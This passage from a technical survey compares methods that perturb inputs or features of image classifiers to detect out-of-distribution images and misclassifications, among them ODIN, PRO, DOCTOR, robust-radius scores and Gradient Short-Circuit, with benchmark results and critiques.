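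When a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 was tested with shrunken Tiny ImageNet pictures as the unfamiliar images, Generalized ODIN had an FPR@95 of 4.2%, compared with 52.6% for MSP. ODIN had 48.1% without access to unfamiliar images, although its published figure with tuning was 7.6%. Tuning can't explain every difference, because on CIFAR-100 ODIN without tuning did better than the published version, at 40.6% compared with 57.4%.

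Hsu and colleagues also tested how these detectors respond to new classes and new styles. They trained a network on photographs of 173 classes from DomainNet, which shows the same objects in several styles. One set of unfamiliar images contained photographs of new classes, and another contained quick drawings of the original classes.

| Detector | AUROC, photographs of new classes | AUROC, drawings of known classes |
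|---|---|---|
| MSP | 75.1% | 78.8% |
| ODIN | 69.9% | 96.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 53.6% | 67.4% |
| Generalized ODIN | 69.8% | 96.9% |

ODIN and its successor were excellent at detecting a change of style but worse than MSP at detecting a new class. This is nearly the opposite of what a user needs for rejecting images that the network cannot label correctly, since a drawing of a known class still has a correct label.

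### ODIN in later benchmarks

ODIN improved detection in some later tests and worsened it in others. Chen and colleagues used the protocol of OpenOOD, a shared benchmark that runs many detectors on the same networks and datasets. On OpenOOD's standard CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18, ODIN's average FPR@95 was 63.81%, compared with 37.21% for MSP. Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, also found that ODIN did worse on CIFAR-10, where FPR@95 rose from 29.94% to 51.55%, but slightly better on CIFAR-100, where it fell from 57.49% to 54.49%.

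Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, had found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where ODIN lowered the average FPR@95 from 60.53% to 39.12% with a smaller ResNet-20. The choice of unfamiliar images does not fully explain the difference, because both groups tested on scenes from the Places365 collection, and ODIN lowered FPR@95 from 70.05% to 45.86% in Huang and colleagues' test but raised it from 42.47% to 70.34% in Chen and colleagues'. The benefit evidently depends on the network or the settings, so a good result on one network is weak evidence for another.

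On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues found that ODIN's input perturbation brought no further improvement, so they set $\epsilon$ to zero. Using temperature scaling alone, ODIN still beat MSP, with an average FPR@95 of 72.99% against 76.96%. A Mahalanobis detector with a small input step did worse than both, at 81.69%. Huang and colleagues suspect that its Gaussian model of each class fits less well with 1,000 classes.

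Chen and colleagues' ImageNet results separate near from far. ODIN raised FPR@95 on near-OOD images from 65.68% to 72.50% and lowered it on far-OOD images from 51.45% to 43.96%. (The text of their appendix claims that ODIN did worse on far-OOD images for every network, but their own table contradicts this.)

A single metric can also hide a failure. Regmi used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that match the bird about 90% of the time. The unfamiliar images were backgrounds with no bird. ODIN's AUROC was 84.88%, better than MSP's 77.18%, but its FPR@95 was 100%. This can happen if a little over 5% of the bird pictures score below every empty landscape, because a threshold that accepts 95% of the birds then accepts all the landscapes too. Regmi proposes a variant that perturbs only the pixels with the largest gradients, which should leave most of the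 background unchanged.

### PRO lowers the score

PRO replaces a confidence score $C(x)$ with the lowest value that the score takes near the image:

$$C^{*}(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} C(x+\delta)$$

Finding this minimum exactly is impractical for a neural network, so Chen and colleagues approximate it with $K$ gradient steps:

1. Set $x_0 = x$ and record $C(x_0)$.
2. Compute the gradient of $C$ at the current image $x_t$.
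3. Step downhill: $x_{t+1} = x_t - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x C(x_t)\right)$.
4. Record $C(x_{t+1})$, and return to step 2 until $K$ steps are complete.
5. Return the smallest recorded score.

Here $\epsilon$ is the length of one step, so a pixel can move by up to $K\epsilon$, which is more than the formula above allows. The published settings refer to the algorithm, so a reimplementation of PRO should follow it rather than the formula. For $K$ steps, PRO needs $K+1$ forward passes and $K$ backward passes. Chen and colleagues limit $K$ to 7 and recommend small steps. With small steps, performance improved steadily as $K$ grew.

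Step 5 matters because a step down the gradient can overshoot and raise the score. Chen and colleagues saw this happen to many unfamiliar images when $\epsilon$ was large. It can happen when the step crosses a decision boundary. MSP then becomes the probability of a different class, and it rises as the image moves further into that class.

PRO works with any differentiable score. Chen and colleagues apply it to MSP, to MSP with a temperature, to the negative entropy of the softmax probabilities, and to a generalised entropy called GEN:

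$$C_{\mathrm{GEN}}(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j^{\gamma}(1-p_j)^{\gamma}$$

The sum covers the $M$ largest probabilities, and $\gamma$ controls how much the small ones count. Chen and colleagues omit the minus sign from their printed formula, but without it confident predictions would score lower. On CIFAR-10 they use $\gamma = 0.1$, $M = 10$ and five steps of 0.001 on normalised images. They call this detector PRO-GEN.

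### Why raising the score can hurt

Chen and colleagues attribute ODIN's losses to near-OOD images. Confidence is already high on familiar images, so the upward step changes it little, but the step raises confidence too much on near-OOD images.

Suppose a two-class network with ordinary softmax gives a familiar image a logit gap of 3 and a near-OOD image a gap of 2, so their confidences are 95.3% and 88.1%. Suppose also that a perturbation changes the first gap by 1 and the second by 3. If it increases the gaps, they become 4 and 5, and the near-OOD image now ranks first, at 99.3% against 98.2%. If it decreases them, the familiar image drops to 88.1%, while the near-OOD image crosses the decision boundary and has 73.1% confidence in its new top class. The familiar image's lead then grows from 7 to 15 points.

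The order changed in this example because the unfamiliar image had the steeper slope. The ceiling on confidence does not by itself worsen AUROC or FPR@95, which depend only on the order of the scores. At ODIN's usual temperature, the scores are also far from the ceiling, because they all stay close to one divided by the number of classes. Detection also got worse on some far-OOD images. On the OpenOOD CIFAR-10 network, ODIN's FPR@95 on house numbers rose from 25.82% to 68.61%.

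To first order, an upward step adds $\epsilon\|\nabla C\|_1$ to the score and a downward step subtracts the same amount. If a familiar and an unfamiliar image have equal scores and the familiar one has the larger gradient norm, an upward step ranks them correctly and a downward step ranks them in the wrong order. The reverse is true if the familiar image has the smaller gradient norm. Small upward and downward steps therefore cannot both help for the same network, score and images.

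Yet Liang and colleagues found larger gradients for familiar images, while Chen and colleagues found that familiar scores move less. The temperature explains part of this. With $g_j$ again the logit gap to class $j$, differentiating the softmax gives

$$\nabla_x \log S_c(x;T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j\neq c} S_j(x;T)\,\nabla g_j(x)$$

When a prediction is confident at $T=1$, every other class has a tiny $S_j$, so the gradient nearly vanishes even if the gaps are steep. At $T=1000$, the $S_j$ are almost equal and no longer damp the gradient. The score of a confident familiar image can therefore be very stable at $T=1$ but very responsive at $T=1000$.

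Huang and colleagues found a similar reversal with gradients taken with respect to the weights. Familiar images produced larger gradients when the loss compared the output with a uniform distribution, but smaller gradients when the loss was the usual one for the predicted class. Their detector, GradNorm, uses the size of the uniform-distribution gradient as its score and does not perturb the image. Its FPR@95 on ImageNet averaged 54.70%, well below ODIN's 72.99%.

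This damping also weakens the evidence for PRO's premise. The network is more confident on familiar images on average, and high softmax scores change less under perturbation, so a difference in average shift between familiar and unfamiliar images could merely reflect the difference in confidence. Determining whether the perturbation adds anything requires comparing detection results for the same score with and without it.

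### What PRO's proof guarantees

Chen and colleagues' Claim 1 is the result that keeping the average worst-case loss below $\mathcal{E}$ keeps the average perturbed confidence on familiar images above $e^{-\mathcal{E}}$. Its assumption that the top class is the true class turns out to be unnecessary. Whichever class comes first, its probability is at least as high as the true class's, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_\delta \log p_{\max}(x+\delta)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\min_\delta \log p_y(x+\delta)\right] > -\mathcal{E}$$

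and the minimum of $e^{-\mathcal{E}}$ follows as before. But this also means that the bound covers wrong predictions along with right ones, and it gives no reason to think that a familiar image with a stable score has the correct label.

The bound concerns an average, but FPR@95 depends on the least confident familiar images. If $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.1, the condition on the loss still holds when 95% of familiar images keep a perturbed confidence near 1 and the other 5% fall to about 0.135. This is because $-\log 0.135$ is about 2, and 5% of 2 is 0.1. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images could then be as low as about 0.14, and most unfamiliar images would probably pass it.

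Claim 1 also sets no limit for unfamiliar images, so a network that held its confidence at 99% on every unfamiliar image, before and after perturbation, could satisfy the claim and make PRO useless. Chen and colleagues argue informally that training never rewards stability on images it doesn't include. This is plausible, but stability can carry over from familiar images to similar ones, and near-OOD images are similar by definition.

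A version of the claim for entropy also gets weaker as the number of classes grows. With $\mathcal{E}$ at 0.1, the upper bound on average entropy for familiar images rises from 0.52 with ten classes to 0.97 with 1,000 (in natural-log units). The guarantee would therefore be looser on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even with the same training loss.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues average their CIFAR-10 results over six unfamiliar datasets, two near-OOD (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) and four far-OOD (handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes). The table gives FPR@95 followed by AUROC, in per cent. The nearest-neighbour detector measures how close an image's features are to those of training images.

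| Detector | Default network | Corruption-robust network |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.21 / 89.83 | 32.85 / 91.63 |
| ODIN | 63.81 / 86.26 | 68.73 / 78.77 |
| Mahalanobis | 38.11 / 87.88 | 66.81 / 74.92 |
| Nearest neighbour | 27.52 / 92.19 | 30.04 / 93.27 |
| GEN | 41.04 / 90.30 | 42.85 / 92.14 |
| PRO with MSP | 31.38 / 90.06 | 26.36 / 91.62 |
| PRO-GEN | 29.60 / 91.79 | 19.82 / 95.00 |

On the default network, PRO lowered the FPR@95 of both scores, by about 6 points for MSP and 11 for GEN. The AUROC of MSP rose by only 0.23 points, so PRO barely improved its overall ranking. The nearest-neighbour detector was slightly better than PRO-GEN on both metrics, though the two were practically tied on the two near-OOD sets. It needs no gradients, but it does need stored features from the training set.

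PRO also made some cases worse. On handwritten digits, applying it to MSP raised FPR@95 from 23.64% to 28.73%.

The best result, 19.82%, comes from a network trained with learning rate rewinding. Chen and colleagues describe this network as adversarially trained, but they picked their robust networks mainly from a leaderboard for resistance to common image corruptions. Claim 1 assumes a different property. They also had only one copy of this network, compared with three of the default one. Still, within the column, PRO-GEN accepted about a third fewer unfamiliar images than the nearest-neighbour detector.

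In the paper's appendix, PRO's advantage mostly disappears on three more robust CIFAR-10 networks. On LRR-CARD-Deck, an ensemble of several models, adding PRO to GEN raised FPR@95 from 21.42% to 23.91%, although AUROC also rose, from 93.67% to 94.13%. A second ensemble showed the same pattern, with FPR@95 rising from 25.15% to 27.21%. On a network trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each training image, PRO-GEN improved FPR@95 by 0.31 points. Plain MSP, which requires no perturbation, reached 21.41% on LRR-CARD-Deck, close to PRO's best result. Robustness therefore does not reliably make PRO more useful, and changing the network can matter as much as perturbing its input.

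### More classes

The gains nearly disappear on CIFAR-100. With the default network, PRO-GEN had an average FPR@95 of 55.66% and an AUROC of 80.32%, compared with 55.95% and 80.23% for GEN alone. PRO with MSP had a slightly worse FPR@95 than MSP alone (57.72% compared with 57.40%), but its AUROC was half a point higher.

PRO had larger effects on individual datasets than these averages suggest, in both directions. For GEN, it improved FPR@95 on house numbers from 55.45% to 46.81% and worsened it on handwritten digits from 53.92% to 58.07%. PRO could therefore noticeably help or hurt someone who expects one particular kind of unfamiliar image, even though the average barely changes. On each of the four robust CIFAR-100 networks in the appendix, PRO similarly changed GEN's average FPR@95 by one point or less.

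On ImageNet, the appendix reports near-OOD and far-OOD images separately. These are the results for the default network, again as FPR@95 / AUROC:

| Score | Near-OOD, original | Near-OOD, with PRO | Far-OOD, original | Far-OOD, with PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.68 / 76.02 | 65.00 / 76.90 | 51.45 / 85.23 | 52.87 / 85.54 |
| Entropy | 64.96 / 77.38 | 64.55 / 77.66 | 47.86 / 88.01 | 46.57 / 87.85 |
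| GEN | 65.32 / 76.85 | 65.13 / 76.62 | 35.61 / 89.76 | 37.21 / 89.32 |

AUROC never changes by as much as one point, and it sometimes falls. PRO helped more on a network trained with PixMix, another way of altering training images. It lowered the FPR@95 of entropy on that network from 64.69% to 61.71% for near-OOD images and from 46.16% to 41.78% for far-OOD images. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that methods that modify the network's activations work best on ImageNet.

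Their tuned settings for MSP with a temperature on ImageNet included one step of 0.00001, a hundredth of the step length used on CIFAR-10. FPR@95 on far-OOD images was 37.96% with these settings and 46.64% for the baseline with temperature scaling alone. Because the step is so small, the improvement probably comes from a different temperature and not from the perturbation.

To explain the decline, Chen and colleagues measured how much MSP changes on familiar images after the same perturbation of 0.001. It changed least for the CIFAR-10 network and more as the number of classes grew. On ImageNet, the scores of many familiar images barely changed, but a notable share dropped a lot. PRO then lowers the scores of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which shrinks the separation it relies on. The comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 supports this explanation because their images are the same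 size and their default networks have the same architecture. The ImageNet test also used larger images and a deeper network, either of which could contribute to the decline.

The group that proposed PRO reported all of these figures. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) proposes an alternative for already-trained networks, called ROSS, which measures how stable the detection score is around an image instead of only pushing the confidence down. The paper presents this as a more robust use of the same kind of signal, particularly against adversaries who alter images to fool the detector.

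## Measuring the distance to a changed answer to find misclassified images

ODIN and PRO detect images from outside the training distribution, but networks also give wrong labels to ordinary images. DOCTOR, a detector from 2021, looks for these errors by applying a perturbation of fixed size and scoring the new output. Yan and Weng instead enlarge the perturbation until the predicted class changes and use the required size as the score. They compare their method with DOCTOR.

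### DOCTOR's fixed step

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, replace MSP with the sum of the squared softmax probabilities:

$$\hat g(x) = \sum_k p_k^2$$

$\hat g$ is the chance that two labels drawn independently from the softmax output agree. DOCTOR rejects a prediction if $(1-\hat g)/\hat g$ exceeds a threshold. With two classes, this ranks predictions in the same order as the maximum softmax probability (MSP). With three classes, probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% give $\hat g = 0.52$, while 60%, 20% and 20% give 0.44. MSP is 60% in both cases, but DOCTOR rates the first prediction as more reliable, even though its second most likely class is closer in probability to the top one.

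When gradients are available, DOCTOR first changes the image:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left[-\nabla_x \log\frac{1-\hat g(x)}{\hat g(x)}\right]$$

The two minus signs in this formula cancel, so the step raises the rejection ratio and lowers confidence. ODIN's step instead raises confidence, as does the version of DOCTOR's step given by Yan and Weng, who re-tested DOCTOR. Anyone implementing DOCTOR should therefore test both directions.

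With $\epsilon = 0.00035$, the step raised DOCTOR's AUROC on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet from 94.0% to 95.2%. It also cut the false rejection rate, FRR@95, from 17.9% to 13.9%. FRR@95 is the share of correct predictions that a detector rejects when its threshold rejects 95% of the wrong ones. Yan and Weng call it FPR95, which is easy to confuse with the FPR@95 used for ODIN and PRO.

Nearly all of DOCTOR's advantage in this test came from the perturbation, because MSP alone had an AUROC of 93.8%. The size of the gain is uncertain, however, because Granese and colleagues had no validation data, tried 24 step sizes and 11 temperatures, and reported the settings that gave good results on average across their datasets. One of their baseline figures also looks wrong. A variant of DOCTOR that uses only the top probability must rank predictions exactly as MSP does, yet its reported AUROC without the perturbation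 is 68.5%. Rounding or too few thresholds could explain the discrepancy.

### Two estimates of the robust radius

In symbols, the robust radius is

$$r(x) = \min_\delta \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat y(x+\delta) \neq \hat y(x)$$

Computing it exactly is intractable for modern networks, and approximations such as DeepFool need repeated gradient calculations. Yan and Weng save time by measuring the distance along a single direction, that of the fast gradient sign method for the predicted class:

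$$d = \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x\left[-\log p_{\hat y}(x)\right]\right)$$

Moving to $x+td$ changes every pixel by $t$. Their first method, RR-BS, finds the smallest such $t$ by binary search:

1. Run the network, record $\hat y$, and compute $d$ with one backward pass.
2. Start with a small $t$ and double it until the predicted class changes. The last two values of $t$ bracket a change.
3. Test the midpoint. If the class is still $\hat y$, make the midpoint the new lower end; otherwise, make it the new upper end.
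4. Repeat step 3 until the budget of 25 forward passes runs out, and use the remaining bracket as the radius.

Suppose the class stays the same at a step of 0.0004 but changes at 0.0008. The next test is at the midpoint, 0.0006. If the class is still the same there, the bracket shrinks to 0.0006–0.0008, and the next test is at 0.0007. The upper end of the bracket, like DeepFool's result, is an upper bound on the true radius. Doubling the step can also skip a narrow region in which the class changes and then changes back.

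The second method, RR-Fast, replaces the search with a linear estimate. Let $h_i(t) = z_i(x+td)$ be the logit of class $i$ after a step of size $t$. A second forward pass at $t = \alpha$ gives an approximate slope for every class at once:

$$h_i'(0) \approx \frac{h_i(\alpha)-h_i(0)}{\alpha}$$

If the logits change linearly, rival $i$ draws level with the predicted class when $h_{\hat y}(0) + t\,h_{\hat y}'(0) = h_i(0) + t\,h_i'(0)$. Solving for $t$ gives

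$$q_i = \frac{h_{\hat y}(0)-h_i(0)}{h_i'(0)-h_{\hat y}'(0)}$$

This is the gap-over-slope rule along one line. If the denominator is zero or negative, the rival's score never catches up and $q_i$ is infinite. The estimated radius is the smallest $q_i$. The closed form in Yan and Weng's paper has the two slopes in the opposite order, which appears to be a misprint. As printed, it would assign an infinite distance to every rival whose score is catching up.

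For example, suppose the logits are 4, 2 and 1, and a step of 0.01 changes them to 1, 5 and 2. The slopes are −300, 300 and 100. The second logit equals the first at a step of $2/(300+300) = 0.0033$, and the third equals the first at $3/(100+300) = 0.0075$, so the radius is 0.0033. The misprinted formula would give an infinite radius, even though the prediction has changed at 0.01.

Yan and Weng set $\alpha$ to 0.01, which seems large. On one of their networks, the median radius of correct predictions was about 0.0009, so if both numbers use the same pixel scale, the second forward pass usually evaluates a point well beyond the boundary. RR-Fast then measures an average slope across the boundary rather than the slope at the image. Anyone reimplementing RR-Fast should check how much the ranking depends on $\alpha$.

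Yan and Weng tune only the softmax temperature for each method. The temperature cannot change which class has the highest logit, but with more than two classes it changes how much each of the other classes contributes to the gradient, and therefore the direction $d$. They compared the methods on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with their own training method, RAT. FAB is a slower search for the smallest adversarial perturbation, and PGD takes many small gradient steps instead of one large one.

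| Score | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.73% | 2.36 | 952.4 |
| RR-Fast | 95.74% | 1.53 | 824.7 |
| RR-BS | 95.85% | 1.60 | 59.6 |
| RR-BS with PGD | 96.49% | 1.14 | 9.0 |
| FAB | 96.34% | 1.27 | 17.7 |
| DeepFool | 95.83% | 1.42 | 6.0 |

RR-Fast detected errors about as well as RR-BS and was almost 14 times as fast. Its speed relative to MSP is probably less impressive than it looks, because Yan and Weng give their MSP baseline an ODIN-style input step, which already requires a gradient. Their conclusion that detection depends little on how accurately one estimates the radius holds fairly well for AUROC, but using PGD instead of a single gradient cut the AURC of RR-BS by 29%.

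### Training right and wrong examples differently

Wrong predictions do tend to have smaller radii. Yan and Weng measured the median radius on a ResNet-18 after three kinds of training, in units of 0.0001:

| Training | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.91 | 1.67 | 82.9% |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 82.5% |
| Reversed adversarial | 2.49 | 0.45 | 82.5% |

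With standard training, the median distance for correct predictions is about five times that for wrong ones. Both distances are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 8.91 units is less than a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

Adversarial training replaces each training image with a nearby one that has a higher loss. This pushed the boundary away from both correct and wrong predictions, so it did not improve detection. Multiplying every radius by the same factor would not change the AUROC. The ratio between the median radii for correct and wrong predictions rose from 5.3 to 6.8, but medians do not show how much the two distributions overlap. Reversed adversarial training, which uses a nearby image with a lower loss, shrank both medians and did not improve detection either.

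Chen and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 result for PRO from a robust network, but PRO detects unfamiliar images rather than misclassified ones. Making the network more stable on all familiar images can help separate them from unfamiliar ones, but it does not necessarily help separate correct predictions from wrong ones, since both occur on familiar images.

Radius Aware Training (RAT) therefore uses a different objective for each kind of training example:

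$$L_{\mathrm{RAT}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta,y) & \text{if } \hat y(x) = y \\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta,y) & \text{if } \hat y(x) \neq y \end{cases}$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\epsilon$ is 0.001. A single gradient-sign step approximates the maximum or minimum, and the total loss also includes the ordinary cross-entropy on the unchanged image. For a correctly classified image, the maximum penalises any boundary within $\epsilon$ of the image. For a misclassified image, the minimum reduces the penalty if the region of the true class is within that distance. Suppose two misclassified images lie 0.0005 and 0.02 from the region of their true class. A step of 0.001 can move the first across the boundary, which lowers its loss, but the second stays on the wrong side and keeps a high loss. Training therefore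 mainly penalises errors far from the boundary, so the errors that remain should have small radii.

On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, however, ordinary adversarial training improved detection. The AUROC of RR-BS was 92.61% with standard training, 95.48% with adversarial training and 95.85% with RAT. The difference between the last two is smaller than the standard deviation that Yan and Weng report for adversarial training (0.69 points). Most of the improvement therefore does not depend on treating correctly classified and misclassified examples differently. This may be because the network fits nearly all its training images, which leaves few misclassified ones for RAT's second objective.

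### Results against other detectors

The strongest competitor in Yan and Weng's tests is a training method introduced in *OpenMix* (2023). It creates uncertain training examples from images outside the known classes and teaches the network to reject them. For the CIFAR networks, Yan and Weng gave it 300,000 extra images, six times as many as in the CIFAR-10 training set. RAT needs no extra images. The table gives AUROC / FRR@95 (both in per cent) / AURC × 1,000.

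| Detector | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.80 / 58.73 / 4.43 | 86.65 / 52.35 / 50.40 | 86.44 / 45.95 / 69.69 |
| ODIN | 91.32 / 52.82 / 3.48 | 87.30 / 45.74 / 45.44 | 86.44 / 45.95 / 69.69 |
| DOCTOR | 88.68 / 90.65 / 5.54 | 87.07 / 50.74 / 47.51 | 86.41 / 46.09 / 69.79 |
| OpenMix | 95.48 / 12.22 / 2.01 | 90.18 / 36.16 / 34.39 | 86.74 / 45.38 / 65.53 |
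| RAT with MSP | 93.73 / 33.76 / 2.36 | 89.35 / 36.11 / 41.11 | 86.79 / 47.37 / 64.99 |
| RAT with RR-BS | 95.85 / 13.68 / 1.60 | 89.28 / 34.30 / 39.10 | 84.65 / 53.10 / 71.85 |

The CIFAR-10 gain is large enough to matter to reviewers. The standard network makes about 245 errors on 10,000 images, and catching 95% of them with MSP means rejecting about 5,700 correct predictions. The RAT network makes about 240 errors, and catching 95% of them with RR-BS means rejecting about 1,300. OpenMix had a slightly lower false rejection rate but made the classifier a little less accurate.

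On CIFAR-100, OpenMix had the better AUROC and AURC with the WideResNet. With a ResNet-110, it had a slightly better AUROC than RAT with RR-BS (86.60% against 86.35%) but a worse AURC (71.79 against 67.73). RAT can also reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the ResNet-110's from 96.40% to 95.68%, although that network still had a better AURC with RR-BS than the standard one had with MSP.

On ImageNet, RR-BS did worse than MSP on all three metrics, even though RAT had raised the network's accuracy from 76.20% to 77.29%. RAT with MSP had the best AURC, but some of that improvement must come from the higher accuracy. OpenMix's ImageNet result also depends on Yan and Weng's choice of extra data, 1.8 million scenes from Places365. In its original ImageNet experiments, *OpenMix* trained on 100 to 500 classes and took the extra images from an equal number of other ImageNet classes.

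These comparisons mix the effects of the score with those of training. RAT's networks also train with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. A CIFAR-10 WideResNet trained with Mixup but not RAT had an AUROC of 93.41%, compared with 89.80% for the standard network. Comparing MSP and RR-BS on the same RAT network tests the radius more cleanly. RR-BS improved AUROC by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10, changed it by less than 0.1 on CIFAR-100 and lowered it by 2.1 on ImageNet. PRO's benefit also shrank as the number of classes grew, so an improvement on a ten-class problem is weak evidence that a method will help a network with hundreds of classes.

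### Searching for confident errors

Even if the radius ranks errors no better than MSP overall, it could still find errors that MSP misses. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, compared the size of each perturbation with the size typical for that level of confidence:

$$\mathrm{AdvDist}(x) = \mathrm{MAE}(x,x') - F(\hat p_x)$$

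Here $x'$ is an altered image with a different predicted class, and MAE is the average absolute change per pixel. $F$ is a smooth curve, fitted to all the images, that gives the expected change at confidence $\hat p_x$. A negative distance means the prediction is easier to change than its confidence suggests. The method finds $x'$ with the Boundary Attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and moves it towards the original in random steps while keeping the predicted class different. The attack uses no gradients, and computing the distances requires no correct labels.

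A person then labels the images with the lowest distances first. Bennette and colleagues divide the number of errors found by the number expected from the confidences. For 20 images with an average confidence of 95%, one error is expected, so finding four gives a ratio of 4.

In one experiment, they trained a cat and dog classifier on images that included no black cats, then examined images that it labelled "cat" with more than 65% confidence. After 20 images, their search had found errors at four times the expected rate on average, while the competing searches stayed close to the expected rate. Many of the errors were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds. After 50 images, their search's error rate was still more than twice the expected rate but falling, so errors were most concentrated among the few images with the lowest distances.

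Because the method adjusts for confidence, this is better evidence than a plain AUROC comparison that the distance adds information. But Bennette and colleagues introduced a cause of confident errors in each of their three datasets, by leaving out black cats, converting the test images to greyscale or overtraining the network. Ordinary test sets may contain fewer of these errors. Yan and Weng provide some support on standard benchmarks. They kept only predictions above a confidence threshold, and as they raised it, every detector's AUROC fell, but the robust radius's AUROC fell least.

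A small radius can also mean that an image is difficult or unusual. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) argues that radii should vary with both difficulty and unusualness. This helps explain why the radius can indicate errors, but a classifier may still label a difficult image correctly.

### Stability under ordinary image changes

A detector can also test stability without searching for the boundary, by applying changes that should not affect the label, such as mirroring or slight blurring. These tests measure something different from the radius. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) points out that two images can be equally far from a curved boundary and still differ in how often natural variation changes their labels.

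*Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) measured the KL divergence between the softmax outputs for an image and its mirror image. On ImageNet, this score had an AUROC of 85.2%, compared with 84.2% for MSP. On CIFAR-100, the AUROCs were 83.5% and 83.4%. After adversarial training, the KL score's AUROC fell to 82.5% while MSP's rose to 84.2%, so greater robustness did not help here either.

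Bahat and colleagues trained a small neural network on the logits for the original image and several altered versions, using predictions labelled correct or wrong. It did better, with 87.5% on ImageNet. They did not report a similar detector trained on the original logits alone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the image changes and how much from the labels.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested stability more widely. They applied six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, more brightness, more contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their score combines how often the label stays the same with how little the top probability moves. It requires seven forward passes and took 8 to 15 times as long as MSP. On unaltered test images, it had a lower average AUROC than MSP in every family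 of models:

| Models | MSP | Stability score |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks with frozen features | 87.6% | 81.9% |
| Vision transformers | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 90.4% |

Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the top two logits, and $\Delta$ the vector of changes in all the logits. If an image change alters the predicted class, then

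$$\gamma(x) \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

The label can therefore change only if the gap is small or the logits move a lot. One forward pass already gives the gap, so stability adds information only if the logits move more for wrong predictions than for correct ones with the same gap. On ordinary images, they hardly moved more. When Kalita and Singh grouped images by gap, the size of the movement predicted errors within the groups with an average AUROC of 51.5%, close to guessing. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, the share of unchanged labels had an AUROC of 50.8%, while the logit gap reached 77.3%.

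This is strong evidence against using mild image changes to find errors on ordinary images, but it doesn't settle whether the robust radius is useful. RR-BS follows the gradient of each image, and the slope in that direction can differ between images that respond similarly to blur or rotation. A direct test would repeat Kalita and Singh's comparison within groups of equal logit gap, but with the radius as the score.

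Two of their other results favour perturbing the image. Averaging the softmax outputs over mirrored and slightly shifted copies raised AUROC on the CIFAR-10 networks from 92.0% to 93.9%. The averaging improves the estimate of the class probabilities rather than measuring disagreement. On images corrupted by noise, a score based only on the response to blurring had an AUROC of 87.8%, compared with 75.3% for the logit gap. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the label changes, the noise probably caused the original label.

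Detectors that use internal features can be redundant for a similar reason. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) found that much of what these detectors measure about the separation between classes is already in MSP and adds little when combined with it. They found useful additional information in how typical an image's features are for the predicted class, measured after removing the main directions of variation.

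## Perturbing the internal features of image classifiers

A detector can also perturb the image's feature vector, the final hidden state, instead of the image itself. This saves computation because the detector only has to repeat the last layer, which in a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes is one multiplication of 2,048 features by a matrix of weights. But the detector needs access to the hidden states, so it can't work through an interface that returns only labels or probabilities.

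A detector that perturbs internal features also misses instability in the layers before them. Suppose two images have features at the same distance from a decision boundary, but a small pixel change moves the second image's features ten times as far as the first's. Changing the second prediction then takes a pixel change only about a tenth as large, yet both predictions look equally stable when the detector perturbs their features.

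If the output layer is linear, adding a fixed perturbation to the features changes the logits by the same amount for every image, so measuring this change adds no information to the original logits. Two methods from 2025 avoid this problem by making the perturbation depend on the image's features. Gradient Short-Circuit deletes some of the features, and P-OCS (perturbations in the orthogonal complement subspace) randomly changes part of the feature vector.

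### Gradient Short-Circuit

Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, start from the idea that unfamiliar images often get a high logit by accident, because a few features happen to match the predicted class. Deleting those features should lower the logit sharply. A familiar image should lose less, because its logit depends on many features. The default version has five steps:

1. Run the network and record the feature vector $F$, the logits $z$ and the predicted class $c$.
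2. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla_F z_c$.
3. Set the 5% of features with the largest $|g_i|$ to zero, which gives $F'$.
4. Estimate every new logit to first order: $z'_k \approx z_k + \nabla_F z_k \cdot (F'-F)$.
5. Use the energy score, $\log\sum_k e^{z'_k}$, as the confidence score.

For example, suppose the predicted class has weights (3, 1, 1, 1), and two images have features (1, 2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1, 0). Both get a logit of 8. Deleting the first feature reduces the logit to 5 for the first image and 2 for the second, so the detector can distinguish them.

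The table shows FPR@95 / AUROC, in per cent, for DenseNets. The first two results columns show averages over six sets of unfamiliar images, and the last shows averages over four sets that resemble the training images. ConjNorm estimates how common an image's features are among familiar images.

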